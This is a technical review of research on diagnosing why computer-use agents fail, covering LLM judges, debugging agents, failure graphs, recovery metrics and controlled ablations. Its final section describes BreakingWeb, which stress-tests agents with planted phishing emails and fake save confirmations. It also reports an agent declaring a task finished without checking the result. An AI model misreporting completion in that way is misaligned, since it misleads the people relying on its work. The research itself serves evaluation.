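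Splitting a 60-step run into six parts means the model looks at about ten steps at a time. Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on 932 runs in which agents managed orders and listed products on an e-commerce platform. WebJudge, which selects key screenshots and judges them together, was right on 92.9% of runs with fewer than ten steps but only 75.0% of runs with 50 to 80. GUIDE stayed between 93% and 98% at every length. The group with the longest runs may contain as few as 44, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

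Removing the division into subtasks reduced the system's accuracy from 95.8% to 74.1%, below the 85.6% from a single plain prompt. The detailed diagnostic instructions evidently work badly on a whole run. Replacing the final model with a rule that counts any run with an imperfect subtask as a failure reduced accuracy to 87.4%, because agents often recover from mistakes.

These figures all concern the verdict on whether the run succeeded. GUIDE also lists faulty steps, but Zhai and colleagues didn't compare those lists with human labels. The results show that dividing a run into subtasks helps a judge notice a failure, and it may also help locate the cause. But a mistake in one subtask could make steps in the next three look wrong, leaving a developer with several candidates and no indication of which came first.

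### CUADebugger

A model that reads a run can also misjudge it by relying on the agent's account of what happened. AgentTrek, one of the judges in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, receives the full list of actions but only the final screenshot, and it labeled 326 of the 587 failed runs as successes. Another judge with similar information mislabeled about 79, so the missing screenshots can't be the only reason.

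CUADebugger, the diagnostic agent in *CUADebug*, compares the agent's account with the screen at each step it inspects. It works on recorded desktop runs as follows:

1. It receives the request, the error categories and an index of the run. For each step, the index shows the type of action, whether it produced an error message and whether there is a screenshot.
2. It chooses a step to inspect. A tool returns the action, the agent's reasoning, any error message, and the screenshots from before and after.
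3. It writes a short note on what it found. Older screenshots later drop out of its context to save space, but the notes remain.
4. It works backwards from the end of the run, as the human annotators did, to find the earliest new mistake.
5. It submits a report naming the root-cause step and the type of error, with evidence, a correction and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The report also summarises what the agent intended and what actually happened at every inspected step.

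For the chart run, a correct report would name step 21 and the subtype for misread content, and recommend selecting "Points and Lines" before continuing. These reports are meant to guide a second attempt. Agents that had them completed about twice as many tasks as agents that had only the history.

CUADebugger can also search a memory of earlier failures. It is instructed to compare each remembered case with the current screenshots and ignore any that don't match.

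The debugger is told to stop at the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, but because it searches backward, it reaches the latest mistake first. To check for an earlier one it has to keep reading, and each extra step requires another call and two more images. It is also told to start with suspicious steps, such as those with error messages or repeated actions. Step 21 of the chart run has neither, because the click worked and the wizard moved on. The debugger would find this step only by tracing the missing lines back to the dialog where the agent should have chosen them.

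### How often CUADebugger is right

The researchers compared CUADebugger with a single prompt that asks for the same diagnosis. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debugging model, the results on failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were:

| What the debugger got right | Single prompt | CUADebugger |
|---|---|---|
| Error family (one of four) | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Error subtype (one of 29) | 30.1% | 37.1% |
| Exact step | 21.0% | 29.4% |
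| Within two steps | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Exact step and subtype together | 11.2% | 19.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 143 runs, which would make the last row 16 fully correct diagnoses with the single prompt and 28 with CUADebugger. The joint score also rose with the other two debugging models, from 7.6% to 14.6% with Qwen 3.5 and from 4.9% to 15.3% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The best combination still got the cause or the step wrong in about four out of five runs.

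It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the search itself. The single prompt includes the text of the whole run but at most the last few screenshots, so it omits the screen where an early mistake happened. A fairer test would give both methods every screenshot, though a 50-step run might then be too long for one prompt.

Finding the right step seems to make the cause much easier to name. CUADebugger found the exact step in 42 of the 143 runs and named the right subtype in 28 of those, or two thirds. In the 101 runs where it chose another step, it named the right subtype only a quarter of the time. Some of this difference may be because the step and the subtype are both obvious in easier runs.

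CUADebugger's results on other agents' runs were mixed. Across six pairings of three debugging models with failed runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen 3.5, its joint score was higher than the single prompt's in two, equal in one and lower in three. The researchers suggest that a weaker model may have the evidence and still not revise its diagnosis. But some of these results may rest on as few as 11 runs, in which case one run would move the score by nine points. The results don't show whether the method generalizes to other agents.

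Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. The researchers report F1 scores for 125 of Claude's runs:

| Error family | Runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 76 | 0.85 |
| Perception | 25 | 0.78 |
| Grounding and interaction | 11 | 0.59 |
| External and system | 13 | 0.35 |

The low score for system failures is unsurprising because a faulty checker leaves no sign in the screenshots, and the agent's work may look correct or nearly so. A debugger told that the run failed will tend to blame the agent. CUADebugger and the human annotators disagreed about this kind of failure in one of the paper's examples. The score for grounding errors comes from only eleven runs, too few to measure accuracy well.

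These F1 scores are possible only if CUADebugger names the right family in at least 63% of runs, but the main table reports 54% to 61%, depending on the debugging model. The two sets of results probably come from different versions of the system. The correct family is "reasoning and control" in 76 of the 125 runs, so a debugger that always gave that answer would be right 61% of the time. By the main table's figures, CUADebugger is no more accurate than that at naming the family, although a debugger that always gave the same answer would be useless to a developer.

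### Naming a broad cause

A recent phone study reports much better results for a simpler task. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWeave*, trained a small phone agent and wanted to know which kinds of failure the training had reduced. They had GPT-6 Astra read each failed run, with its screenshots, actions, the agent's responses and the checker's output. It assigned one of five causes:

- The agent couldn't find or operate the right element on the screen.
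- It knew which function it needed but couldn't reach it.
- It misunderstood the task or made a wrong plan.
- It attempted part of the task but left a detail missing or wrong.
- It skipped part of the task altogether.

The instructions address two of the errors described above. The annotator must trust the screenshots over the agent's stated thoughts, and it must label the earliest error that the agent never corrected.

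Two authors then independently labelled 50 failed runs, without seeing the model's labels or knowing which agent had produced each run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with one author on 94% of the runs (kappa 0.91) and with the other on 96% (0.94), while the authors agreed with each other on 90% (0.86).

The comparison with CUADebugger is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra is far newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The failures may also have been easier to diagnose, since they came from agents with only 8 billion parameters and some of the mistakes were obvious. For example, one agent that was asked to paste something into a note typed the words "Pasted content here". All 50 runs also came from a single benchmark.

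Still, a broad cause should be easier to name than a step. There are only a few causes to choose from, whereas a run may have fifty steps. The cause is also often the same whichever faulty step the reader picks. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the agent had to unfollow accounts on the social network Mastodon. After each unfollow, it tapped the same button again, which had changed to "Follow", so it kept following and unfollowing the same accounts. A reader could pick any of those taps and name the same cause, a failure to operate the right element. To name the step, the reader has to find the first tap that mattered and define the faulty step as the annotators did. In the chart run, the faulty step could be 21 or 46 depending on the definition, but the cause is a misread dialog either way.

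The choice of categories can also make agreement easier. The scheme used by He and colleagues has no separate category for verification errors, so their annotators never had to decide whether the Mastodon agent had tapped the wrong thing or failed to notice what its taps did. Dong and colleagues' judge models had to make such decisions about causes, and their kappa was only 0.41.

Broad labels are useful mainly when counted over many failures, because some of the individual errors cancel out. On one benchmark, He and colleagues counted the failures before and after training, and those caused by not finding or operating the right element fell from 77 to 56. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with much weaker readers. Their three procedures rarely found the right step in the Magentic-One logs, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most failures.

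## Patterns found by comparing many runs

A diagnosis of one run is often wrong, but a developer usually has hundreds of runs. If agents keep going wrong in the same dialog, the developer can work on that dialog without knowing for certain why any particular run failed. But someone first has to decide which screens count as the same place, since two visits to one dialog may show different products, dates or pop-ups.

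### Merging runs into one graph

*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats two screens as the same state if they allow the same useful action at the same point in a task. For example, the pages for two different products are the same state. In a maps app, the page for setting up directions and the page showing the route look alike, but they are separate states because the user has a different decision to make on each.

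GUITAR builds one graph for each app or website. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, does the work in five stages:

1. It describes each recorded screenshot in words.
2. Using the task, the descriptions and the actions, it reduces each run to a chain of states, such as "search page", "results list" and "product page".
3. It merges the chains from all runs into a graph, with states as points and the moves between them as arrows.
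4. It goes back to each chain and renames its states to match the graph.
5. It assigns every screenshot to one of the states.

People then corrected the assignments from the last stage for the main analysis. They changed none for the CNN app but a quarter of those for Maps. Skipping the corrections hardly changed which states had the most failures.

The graph makes it possible to compute a success rate for each state $s$ and for each transition from $s_i$ to $s_j$:

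$$C(s) = \frac{\text{successful steps at } s}{\text{visits to } s}, \qquad T(s_i, s_j) = \frac{\text{correct moves from } s_i \text{ to } s_j}{\text{tries at that move}}.$$

A small example from the paper shows why both are needed. The correct route through an app is $A \to A \to B \to C$, where the first move stays on the same screen, perhaps to fill in another field. Suppose one agent always fails at $A \to A$ and another always fails at $A \to B$, with no other mistakes. Both agents get two of the three steps right, and they have the same state success rates, $C(A) = 1/2$ and $C(B) = 1$, because both mistakes happen at $A$. Only their transition rates differ. The agent with $T(A,A) = 0$ needs help filling in the screen, and the agent with $T(A,B) = 0$ needs help leaving it.

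### One recorded path as the standard

These rates depend on how GUITAR defines a wrong step. Its runs come from AndroidControl and Mind2Web, two collections of tasks that people demonstrated on phones and websites. The paper reports that the steps have correctness labels but doesn't give the rule for assigning them. Most likely, an agent's action counts as correct only if it matches what the demonstrator did on that screen.

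The formula for $T$ is further evidence of this. If an agent taps the wrong button, we can tell which transition it was attempting only if a recording shows which one came next. The paper also mentions a "prescribed next action" for each step. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, early benchmarks of this kind, including AndroidControl, usually compare agents with a single recorded path.

If so, GUITAR counts some valid choices as failures. *DigiData* (2025), which describes a dataset for phone agents, warns that step-by-step scoring typically accepts one path and can overlook others. An agent that opens the search page from a menu would be marked wrong if the demonstrator tapped the magnifying glass. A state could therefore look like a weak point just because it offers several good options. The standard also reflects the habits of a few people, since *On the Effects of Data Scale on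 UI Control Agents* (2024) reports that 20 annotators recorded AndroidControl.

In this kind of test, each step starts from a recorded screen, whatever the agent did before, so the agent's mistakes don't change the screens it sees later. A "failure" in GUITAR therefore means one mismatched step, and the results don't show whether the agent would have recovered or finished the task.

### How concentrated the failures are

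Zhang, Bai and their co-authors tested eight agents on three apps and three websites. On average, 60.4% of the failures fell in 20% of the states. The 95% interval, 36.1% to 76.2%, is so wide that it probably describes the spread across the 48 pairings of an agent with an app or website, not the uncertainty in the average. The automatically built graphs have only 7 to 17 states each, so 20% of the states is one to three kinds of screen.

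Some of this concentration arises because agents visit some states more often than others. On the three apps for which the paper gives visit counts, the most visited quarter of states accounted for 52% of steps. If agents had been equally likely to fail at every step, about half of their failures would have occurred in that quarter. The researchers compared the failures with an even spread over states, which makes 60.4% look more striking than it is. Success rates per state are better evidence because they adjust for the number of visits. At the weak states that the researchers later targeted, agents got only 18% of steps right.

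The researchers also argue, correctly, that an overall success rate hides failures on rare but important screens, but there is very little data on those screens. The percentages for Maps are consistent with as few as 192 recorded steps, seven of them in the rarest quarter of the states. A 50% success rate on a screen means almost nothing if the agent visited it only twice.

The researchers read failures from the weak points and sorted them by type. In 28.7% of them, the agent misjudged whether the task was finished, and in 27.3% it missed a change on the screen or wrongly assumed that nothing more was needed. Both types would usually count as verification errors in this report. Another 18.2% involved instructions with several requirements, and 11.2% involved a particular control, such as a filter, that the agent didn't know how to use.

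The graphs seem most useful for comparing two versions of one agent. The researchers compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model that had been trained in different ways. Both mostly struggled in the same places, but their weak points in Maps differed. One version misread the map or chose the wrong target on the route page, while the other typed the wrong place on the search page for the starting location. A developer could not see this shift from an overall score.

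### Extra help at the weak points

To test whether the weak states mattered, the researchers gave agents advice at those states. At each step, their software looks up the three states that best match the current screen and history. If any of them has a recorded error rate above 60%, a small model reads the transitions around those states and writes a sub-goal. The sub-goal replaces the task goal in the agent's prompt, and the original goal stays as background. This rule selects states by failure rate, whereas the 60.4% figure is based on ranking them by number of failures, so the two sets of "bottlenecks" may differ.

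Advice given only at the weak states raised step success by 2.8 points on average, while the same kind of advice at every state lowered it by 3.2 points. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from choosing the right states. The comparison shows that sub-goals from a small model help agents where they are weak and hinder them elsewhere, but to show how well the graph chooses states, the researchers would also need to give the same amount of advice at randomly chosen states.

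The 2.8-point gain came from testing on runs that were also used to build the graph. When the researchers built the graph from two thirds of the runs and tested on the rest, the gain fell to 1.88 points. Of 36 pairings of agent and app, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and 3 got worse. With three more apps, the average gain was 3.09 points. Part of the gain may come from imitation, because the advice describes what demonstrators usually did on such screens, and agents probably score higher for doing the same.

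### Drift and recovery in live runs

GraceBench, the phone benchmark from Zhang, Liang and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by letting agents operate real phones. Eleven models each attempted 169 tasks in ten apps twice, once with a short instruction and once with a detailed one that described a way to do the task. Each of the 3,718 runs was limited to 15 actions.

The researchers explored each app beforehand and built a graph of its screens. For each task, they marked the valid routes through the graph. A judge model then used video of each step to decide whether the agent was on a valid route, had made no progress, had left the route (a deviation) or had returned to it (a recovery). Human reviewers checked 3,487 steps, and their labels agreed well with the model's (kappa was 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries).

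The main measures are these:

- Deviation rate is the share of steps that take the agent off the valid routes, leaving out steps in which it waits or declares the task finished.
- Loop burden is the share of steps spent repeating actions without progress, counted only in runs that contain a loop.
- Recovery success is the share of wrong turns from which the agent gets back to a valid route.
- Recovery ability also rewards speed. Over $N$ wrong turns it is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to return, or 0 if the agent never returns.

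If an agent takes two wrong turns, recovers from one after two steps and never recovers from the other, its recovery success is 50% and its recovery ability is 0.25.

The table gives results for six of the models with detailed instructions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Deviation rate | Loop burden | Recovery success | Recovery ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 38.7% | 56.5% | 0.45 |
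| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 44.7% | 68.6% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 18.6% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 19.3% | 52.8% | 81.1% | 0.70 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 33.1% | 55.6% | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 78.9% | 0.60 |

With either kind of instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks of the eleven models but recovered from the smallest share of its wrong turns. GUI-Owl recovered from 82% of its wrong turns but completed only a sixth of the tasks.

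### Why the best finisher seems to recover worst

Each model's recovery rate is measured on its own mistakes, which differ in difficulty, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate doesn't show that it is bad at recovering or that recovery doesn't matter. Suppose two agents each recover from nine in ten easy mistakes and four in ten hard ones. If one agent makes ten of each, it recovers from 13 out of 20, or 65%. If the other makes only the ten hard ones, it recovers from 4 out of 10, or 40%, so it scores lower despite making fewer mistakes and being equally good at recovering.

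Scoring against the graph may also penalise an agent for taking a different route to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 63.9% of the tasks with both detailed and short instructions, but it completed 73.9% of the required transitions with detailed instructions and 62.6% with short ones. It must sometimes have reached the goal without following the expected route. If it took a valid route that was missing from the graph, the judge would record a deviation with no recovery.

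Zhang, Liang and their co-authors tried to make a fairer comparison by matching runs with the same task and instruction type whose deviations began at about the same time and after similar progress. Runs that returned to a valid route within three decisions succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% for runs that did not. The gap suggests that recovering quickly helps, but it could also arise because some mistakes are easier to undo, which the matching didn't control for. Even among runs that recovered from every deviation, only 408 of 1,301 succeeded.

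With detailed instructions, 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful ones. Looping can cause a failure by using up the 15 allowed actions, but an agent may also start looping because it is already stuck.

Comparing the two kinds of instruction gives firmer evidence. If agents failed mainly because they couldn't work out a route, detailed instructions should have helped them finish. These instructions lowered the deviation rate by about five points, but agents completed 639 of the 1,859 tasks with them and 655 without them. Not knowing the route was therefore probably not the main obstacle for these models as a group. Individual models varied, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's completion rate was ten points higher with the detailed instructions.

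### Scoring steps without labelled faults

A graph only helps where the same screens keep coming up. Other methods learn from many runs what an ordinary step looks like, then score each step of a new failed run against that. They don't need anyone to label the faulty steps in the training runs, which is the most labor-intensive part of the work. So far, researchers have tested these methods on logs of text and tool calls, not on desktop screenshots.

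**Learning from success.** Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, train on about 100 successful runs of a tool-using agent. A language model reads each run, and its internal activity at step $t$ supplies a vector $h_t$. A small network learns how these vectors usually change over a successful run and produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}_t$ of each one. Training minimises the total error, and the error on a single step of a failed run then serves as that step's score:

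$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2\Big], \qquad e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2.$$

The method, OAT, flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that about 20% of the steps in successful runs would exceed it, so a developer should expect around ten false alarms in 50 ordinary steps.

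This method can also flag unusual steps that are harmless and miss mistakes that look ordinary. At step 21 of the chart run, for example, the agent wrote that the right option was already selected and moved on. Many successful runs must contain a similar step, so the method would probably miss this one unless the vector captures the highlight in the screenshot.

**Learning from failure.** Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, start from failed runs whose faulty steps nobody has marked. Most steps even in a failed run are fine, so patterns shared by many steps should describe ordinary behaviour. Their method, SOAP, collects the vectors $v_t$ from all the runs and extracts their main directions of variation. It keeps a band $\mathcal{B}$ of these directions, $V_c$, and scores each step by how little it has in common with them:

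$$S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon}, \qquad q_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \langle v_t, V_c \rangle^2.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The strangest step is often a consequence of the mistake. In one browser run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps trying to get back. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion from later steps to earlier ones:

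$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ measures how much the model reading the log attends to step $i$ while it processes step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. SOAP selects the step with the highest total. The model reading the log is often not the agent, so a large weight is only a hint that the later step depended on the earlier one.

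SOAP uses some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using labelled steps from 20% of the runs, or about a dozen runs in the smallest dataset. On one dataset, setting it to use too few earlier steps made the corrected score less accurate than the uncorrected one.

**Reading what training left behind.** Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, rely on the runs a model went through during its own training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training process makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Comparing the trained model $\pi$ with the earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ should therefore show which actions it learned to prefer. The score for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

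$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. If the earlier model would have clicked "Next" with probability 0.4 and the trained one would do so with probability 0.1, the logarithm is about −1.4, which suggests that clicking "Next" is a bad idea here. In practice the method scores each token and combines the scores within a step. It then names the step with the lowest score, so it always names one, even if the agent did nothing wrong and the checker was at fault.

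Oh and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true advantage of an action over the model's average choice, provided that training reached its optimum. Outsiders can hardly check whether a released model meets that condition. Companies also rarely publish the exact version from before reinforcement learning, so researchers usually substitute an earlier base model. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, the score was used to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. The pick was always a successful attempt when the score was computed with the exact earlier version, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when it was computed with the substitute. A developer whose agent runs on a closed model can't compute the score from that model, but can use a pair of open models to score the agent's log.

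A further risk is that if training rewarded a bad habit, such as declaring success without looking at the result, a model that learned the habit would get a good score for it.

### Training on labelled failures

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two automatic methods to produce over 2,000 labelled failures from teams of agents. For a failed run, an analysing model that knows the right answer goes through the steps in order, proposes a small correction to each and lets the run continue from there. The earliest correction that leads to success marks the faulty step. For a successful run, the software corrupts one step and, if the run then fails, labels that step as faulty.

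An 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to name the agent and the step that caused a failure beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When.

A model trained this way learns what faulty steps look like, including faults that occur in successful runs, but it also learns any errors in the labels. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, a rerun may succeed by luck. If that happens 10% of the time after a harmless correction, and ten harmless steps precede the real mistake, the procedure has a 65% chance of stopping too early. In corrupted runs it is clearer where the failure starts, though an artificial fault may be easier to spot than a misread highlight. Like other forms of replay, the method is hard to use on live websites.

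### From a weak point to a single failure

Suppose a graph of LibreOffice runs showed that agents chose the wrong chart subtype on 40 of 100 visits to the chart wizard. A developer would have good reason to work on how the agent reads that dialog, and could check later whether the error rate had fallen. But the developer couldn't tell from that rate why a new run that used the wizard had failed. The agent may have chosen the right subtype and misspelled "Total". If it chose the wrong one, it may have misread the highlight or forgotten that the user wanted lines. To find out, someone has to look at the screenshot and the reasoning from that step.

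In live runs, failures recorded at one screen can also result from mistakes made on earlier screens. An agent that reaches the "Save" dialog with the wrong chart will fail there however well it handles the dialog. Transition rates help a little because they show which moves go wrong, but they don't show a mistake made 20 steps earlier.

Counts are also useful only when the runs visit the same screens many times. Zhang, Bai and their co-authors chose the apps and websites with the most recorded runs but still had few visits to rare screens. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are spread over so many programs that most dialogs come up only a few times. A developer whose agent fails 15 tasks in a dozen different programs would learn more from reading the 15 runs than from drawing a graph of them.

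## Controlled tests that isolate one component or difficulty

A failed run may contain both a missed click and a bad plan, and a developer cannot tell which to fix first by reading the run or counting others like it. A controlled test gives more direct evidence by changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and comparing the success rates. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks alone and 50% when somebody else places its clicks, bad clicks were lowering its success rate by ten percentage points.

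Researchers usually make one of four changes:

- They replace a component of the agent with a perfect one, or at least a better one.
- They cut the task down to a single step, giving the agent a recorded screen and asking for one action.
- They alter the environment, for example by making a website ignore the first attempt to save.
- They plant an error, so that the agent starts from a state in which a known mistake has already happened.

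All of these tests produce averages over many tasks. To find out whether a bad click caused a particular run to fail, a developer has to correct the click in that run.

### A worked example with two components

Suppose a team tests an agent four times on the same tasks, with and without perfect grounding and with and without perfect planning. The numbers are invented:

| | Agent's own planning | Perfect planning |
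|---|---|---|
| Agent's own grounding | 40% | 65% |
| Perfect grounding | 50% | 90% |

Perfect grounding alone adds 10 points and perfect planning alone adds 25. Together they add 50, so the single swaps leave 15 points unexplained. The simplest account is that, out of 100 tasks, 10 fail only because of bad clicks, 25 only because of bad plans, and 15 because of both. In those 15, fixing the clicks just lets the agent carry out a bad plan accurately. The 15 points are the interaction between the two components:

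$$I = S_{GP} - S_G - S_P + S_0 = 90 - 50 - 65 + 40 = 15.$$

Here $S_0$ is the success rate with no swap, and the other subscripts show which components are perfect. The interaction is a net figure: the tasks that need both fixes minus those that either fix alone would rescue. Some tasks might be of the second kind, since a better plan might use a keyboard shortcut instead of a tiny button. If there were five of these, 20 other tasks would have to need both fixes.

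To divide the whole gain between the two fixes, the team can average what each one adds over both possible orders. If grounding is fixed first, it adds 10 points and planning then adds 40. If planning is fixed first, it adds 25 points and grounding then adds another 25. The averages, called Shapley values in game theory, are 17.5 points for grounding and 32.5 for planning, which add up to 50. They are useful for dividing credit but not for predicting results, because fixing grounding will add either 10 points or 25, depending on whether planning is already fixed.

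Measuring an interaction also takes many tasks. With a separate sample of 100 tasks in each condition, the 95% interval around the 15-point interaction would be about ±18 points, so the true interaction could be zero. With samples the size of OSWorld, the interval would be about ±9 points. Using the same tasks in every condition should narrow it further.

Perfect components are hard to obtain. For grounding, a person can click whatever element the agent describes. For planning, someone has to supply the right next step from whatever state the agent has reached, and a good instruction often contains more than a plan. "Double-click the number inside the frame" would have fixed the slide-number run, but it also describes what is on the screen and specifies the kind of click.

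### Swapping in a better grounder

In practice, researchers tend to substitute a better component rather than a perfect one. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on desktop tasks built from OSWorld runs, with and without Jedi-7B, a small model that locates elements on the screen. The agent took over partway through each run. With Jedi-7B, its success rate rose from 23.4% to 55.8% in the easiest condition and from 11.2% to 29.1% in the hardest.

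The agent noticed existing mistakes about equally often with and without the helper (34.6% and 33.9%), which suggests the gain came from acting more accurately rather than understanding the situation better. But dividing the work between two models also changes what GPT-5.1 has to write at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate grounding completely.

The same model gained much less on phones. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5.1 with a different grounding model, and its success rate rose by 1 to 9 points, depending on the apps and tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's change ranged from a 7-point drop to a 9-point gain. These phone agents received page structure along with each screenshot, so they probably made fewer grounding errors to begin with. How often bad clicks cause a model to fail evidently depends on what the control software shows it.

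### The same task in another app

Tran and colleagues' main experiment keeps the task the same and changes the app. They wrote 100 tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., and prepared each one in several apps with the same purpose, for a total of 520 task-app combinations across 52 apps. A program checks for the same result in every app, and a person confirmed that each combination could be completed using only the actions available to the agent. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld, a popular phone benchmark, and 41 are new.

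Eleven agents given only the instruction succeeded 38.7% of the time in the AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% of the time in the new apps. On tasks that also came from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 81.1% to 52.1%.

The agents may score lower in the new apps because they know the AndroidWorld apps better, since developers have tuned several of the agents on that benchmark, or because the new apps are harder. Memorisation of tasks probably doesn't explain the drop, which was almost the same on newly written tasks (13.8 points, compared with 13.3). Comparing how long people take in each app would help to separate familiarity from difficulty.

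To see whether planning explained the gap, Tran and colleagues gave five agents a list of sub-goals that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the instruction. Success rose by 3.2 points in five app categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. This is a weak test of planning, because Gemini wrote each list without seeing the app and couldn't revise it during the run. A good plan for that app might have helped much more.

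In the categories where the lists helped, they added 6.2 points in the original apps but only 2.3 in the new ones. This matches the worked example, where a better plan helps more when the agent can carry it out. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +13.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Labelling the failures also left their cause unclear. One judge model labelled most of them as planning errors, while another labelled most as grounding or execution errors. Both agreed poorly with human labels for 559 runs, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.13.

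### Finding a control and setting it exactly

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each task to a single action on a stored screenshot. Its 2,209 cases come from desktops, websites and phones. In each, the model must set one control to an exact state, such as a volume slider to 77.7% or a calendar to 25 December 2024. Desktop-Delta Bench also uses stored screenshots, but to test whether models can tell what an action changed.

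The model gives two points, one for where the control is and one for where to click or release the mouse. Annotators drew a box around the whole control and a smaller one around the part that sets the requested state. If the first point lands in the large box but the second misses the small one, the model has found the control, such as a slider, but not the right place on it.

| Model | Found the control | Hit the part that sets it |
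|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% |
| ShowUI-2B | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 5.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 12.7% | 3.6% |

The gap was widest for controls that move continuously. UGround-7B found 82% of sliders but set none of them, while it found 97% of steppers (plus and minus buttons) and hit the right part of 80%. Some gap is inevitable because the inner box is smaller. The inner box is also harder to define, since the median overlap between two annotators' boxes was 68%, compared with 84% for the outer box.

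The benchmark doesn't carry out the click, so it can't confirm Ji and colleagues' conclusion that a model which hits the small box usually reaches the exact state. It takes the resulting state from the annotation, which makes the scores for hitting the box and reaching the state nearly the same by construction. On a real slider, releasing the mouse at the left edge of the box would set a different volume from releasing it at the right edge.

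In the results by type of control, every model scores exactly zero on both measures for seven types, including dropdowns, date pickers and colour pickers. These zeros seem more likely to come from missing data than from a weakness in the models, since it is hard to believe that no model ever found a dropdown. The researchers, however, treat some of them as a weakness in the models.

The most useful part of the study is a small component swap. A helper model describes the target in words, draws a box around it, or does both, and passes the result to the model under test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the helper also running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average scores across the three platforms were:

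| | No box | Box |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Description | 10.2% | 24.1% |

The description adds 0.2 points on its own and 2.8 points when there is also a box, probably because the helper draws better boxes after describing the target. Averaged over both orders of adding the two, the box accounts for 12.6 points of the 14.1-point gain. Locating the target was therefore a large part of this model's difficulty. It could also explain the remaining failures, since the helper's boxes were not perfect. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current agents.

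### Websites that misbehave

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven copies of familiar kinds of website, including email, shopping and stock trading. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once on an altered one. Both attempts use the same instruction and the same checker, which reads the site's stored data.

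Some alterations put misleading content on the site in advance, such as a phishing email or a near-copy of the right product. Others scramble stored records, return temporary server errors, or keep the page from responding to a click. The researchers designed each alteration so that a competent user could notice and work around it.

The pass rates of six agents that read pages as text were 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points lower on the altered sites, an average drop of 22.9 points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's pass rate was 10.0 points lower on the first attempt and 5.7 points lower when they immediately retried the same task.

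The study also reports that, on the harder site, agents failed 49% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. Some of those failures are due to chance, because an agent might also fail a solved task if it tried again on the normal site. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from pass to fail on about 30% of all tasks and, despite the harder site, from fail to pass on 2.5%. The net drop in pass rate is a better measure because chance changes in the two directions should roughly cancel out.

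One kind of alteration caused many of the failures: the website displays a confirmation that a change was saved, but its stored data stays the same. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this fault. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without opening the order to check.

The researchers label each alteration with the main skill needed to recover from it, such as grounding or verification. About 40% of the alterations combine several mechanisms, so the label may not identify why an agent failed. In one "grounding" case, the task is to find the cheapest item in the electronics section. The alteration adds three similar cables at the same price, but it also causes the first two attempts to add anything to the cart to be ignored. An agent may therefore fail the task without making a grounding error.

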